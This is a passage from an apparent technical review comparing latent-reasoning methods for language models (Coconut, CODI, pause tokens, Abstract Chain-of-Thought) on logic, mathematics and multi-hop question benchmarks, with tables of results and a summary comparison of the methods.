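| How the model processes ten of them | All in one pass | One after another, with an eleventh pass for the answer |

The model could do this, but its lower layers must first learn to read the final layer's vectors, which have the form of outputs. Looped models must learn this too.

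Coconut's training removes written reasoning steps in stages, as implicit chain of thought does, but replaces them with continuous thoughts. CODI, a later method, trains one model both to reason in writing and to answer after latent steps. It trains the hidden vector just before the answer in the latent version to match the one in the written version.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, in which the prompt lists many statements of the form "every A is a B" and the model must work out which category something belongs to. With GPT-2, Coconut scored 97%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. They concluded that Coconut's thoughts let the model follow several reasoning paths at once.

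### Pause tokens with the same training

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, provide the most direct comparison of width and depth. They trained one GPT-2 model with Coconut and another with the same stages and format, but with learned pause tokens instead of continuous thoughts. They then removed the thoughts or pauses at test time:

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, extra steps removed | School mathematics | School mathematics, extra steps removed |
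|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Written reasoning | 79.0% | – | 41.9% | – |

On ProsQA, pause tokens did almost as well as continuous thoughts, and neither model needed its extra steps, so the high scores must come from what the models learned in training. The pause model also showed the pattern of several candidate paths that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of search. In mathematics, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by 9 points, and Coconut lost most of its accuracy without its continuous thoughts. The added depth therefore clearly helped on the task whose steps depend on earlier results, but written reasoning did better still.

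Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found the same with both Coconut and CODI. They ended the latent reasoning early, after zero to five of the usual six steps. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. In mathematics, the latent models needed at least some of their steps.

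To separate the effect of latent training from that of the extra computation, the researchers also trained models that could answer immediately, after latent steps, or after written reasoning. On the logic tests, latent steps changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with an immediate answer. In mathematics, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.9 points to a loss of 2.4, and written reasoning was better than latent steps by 3.5 to 29.3 points. So even in mathematics, much of the benefit of latent training may not depend on the added depth.

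The logic tests may need less depth than they appear to. All their facts are in the prompt, so a model could combine them by repeated doubling, which doesn't work for facts stored in the weights. ProsQA questions take three to six steps, and with doubling, six steps need only four of GPT-2's twelve layers. The finding that latent steps are often unnecessary is therefore weak evidence about two-hop recall, which none of these studies tested.

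### Do latent steps follow the chain?

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. The inputs 7, 3 and 4 give the results 7, 22 and 39.

With two steps, the intermediate result was readable throughout the six latent positions, but the model used only the early ones. Liang and Pan changed the second input and then restored the original vectors at one position at a time. Accuracy returned to 100% when they restored the marker that opens the latent steps, to about 80% with the first latent position, and to about 70% with the second. Restoring later positions had no effect. The marker, which mattered most, starts with the same embedding for every question, as a pause token does.

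Both intermediate results were still readable with three steps, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50 gives only five possible values, so a step can erase most of what came before, and the model can often ignore the start of the chain. If 50 is replaced with a prime number, multiplying by any number other than 0 preserves all the information. With that change, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results were no longer readable.

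Latent steps were thus least reliable when the answer depended on the whole chain. Questions about spouses are closer to the prime case, since different performers usually have different spouses. Questions about a person's continent discard more information, since many people share a continent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the task in the prime case involves no stored facts.

### Generated tokens without verbal meaning

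A model can also pass on a result by choosing a particular token, even if the token means nothing to a reader. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) call their version of this Abstract Chain-of-Thought in *Thinking Without Words*. They add 64 new tokens to the vocabulary of an already trained model. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 tokens from this set after the question, then answers in ordinary text.

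Choosing one of 64 tokens can carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so two tokens are enough to identify one of 200 countries, and four are enough to identify one of a million performers. If the model works out that the performer is Lennon, it can write a combination of tokens that stands for him, and the next forward pass can use that combination from the first layer onwards. A dot doesn't identify the performer, even when the model writes the dot itself, as Kimi K2.5 did.

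The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn to use them. In the first part of each training round, the tokens can attend to a written solution but the answer can't, so information about the solution can reach the answer only through the tokens. In the second part, the model writes the tokens from the question alone. After three such rounds, reinforcement learning rewards token sequences that lead to good answers.

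Ramji and colleagues tested the method on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts. The scores are F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one:

| Model | Before training | Pause tokens | Trained written reasoning | Abstract Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro (3B) | 36.8 | 35.2 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.7 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 |
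| Qwen3-8B | 51.1 | 49.0 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4 | 52.1 | 60.9 | 62.1 |

Abstract tokens beat pause tokens by 7 to 10 points, but they also had more training. Before reinforcement learning, their lead on Qwen3-8B was 4.7 points. A better control varies the vocabulary size and keeps the training method the same. With one token, the model can write little more than a row of pauses. HotpotQA scores rose steadily as the vocabulary grew from 1 to 64 tokens, then declined.

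The order of the tokens matters too, unlike the order of identical dots. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the sequences that Qwen3-8B had written, the model's score fell from 57.9 to 49.2, close to its score with pause tokens.

These results support the idea that varied tokens carry useful information forward, but they don't isolate two-hop recall. The model may write some reasoning in words after the abstract tokens, and the HotpotQA score doesn't separate questions that chain two stored facts from other kinds. No one has tested whether the tokens encode a bridge entity such as Lennon.

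### The methods compared

In this table, L is the number of layers in the model. The depth figures are upper limits.

| Method | Serial depth added | Width added | Training needed | Evidence on two-hop recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | None | One column per token | None for some recent models | Higher accuracy on real two-hop and three-hop questions in one researcher's tests, perhaps from more reliable single lookups |
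| Pause tokens | None | One column per token | Works best from pretraining onwards | No direct test with stored facts |
| Back-patching | The number of layers the vector moves down | None | None, but someone must find the right layers | Corrected 32% to 66% of selected failures |
| Ordinary looped transformer | L per extra pass | None | Training with the loop | 0% to 8% on unseen bridges with few combined facts in training, but success with more |
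| Baton | L for the second pass | One or two extra vectors per position | Training from scratch | Best variants 99% to 100% with answer-only training; at most 78% on average, then a decline, with next-token training |
| Continuous chain of thought | L per thought | One column per thought | Gradual replacement of written reasoning, or matching to it | None with stored facts |
| Abstract Chain-of-Thought | L per token | One column per token | Three warm-up rounds, then reinforcement learning | 7 to 10 points above pause tokens on HotpotQA, which does not isolate recall |
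| Written chain of thought | L per token | One column per token | None for most current models | Models combine invented facts that they can't combine when they answer immediately |
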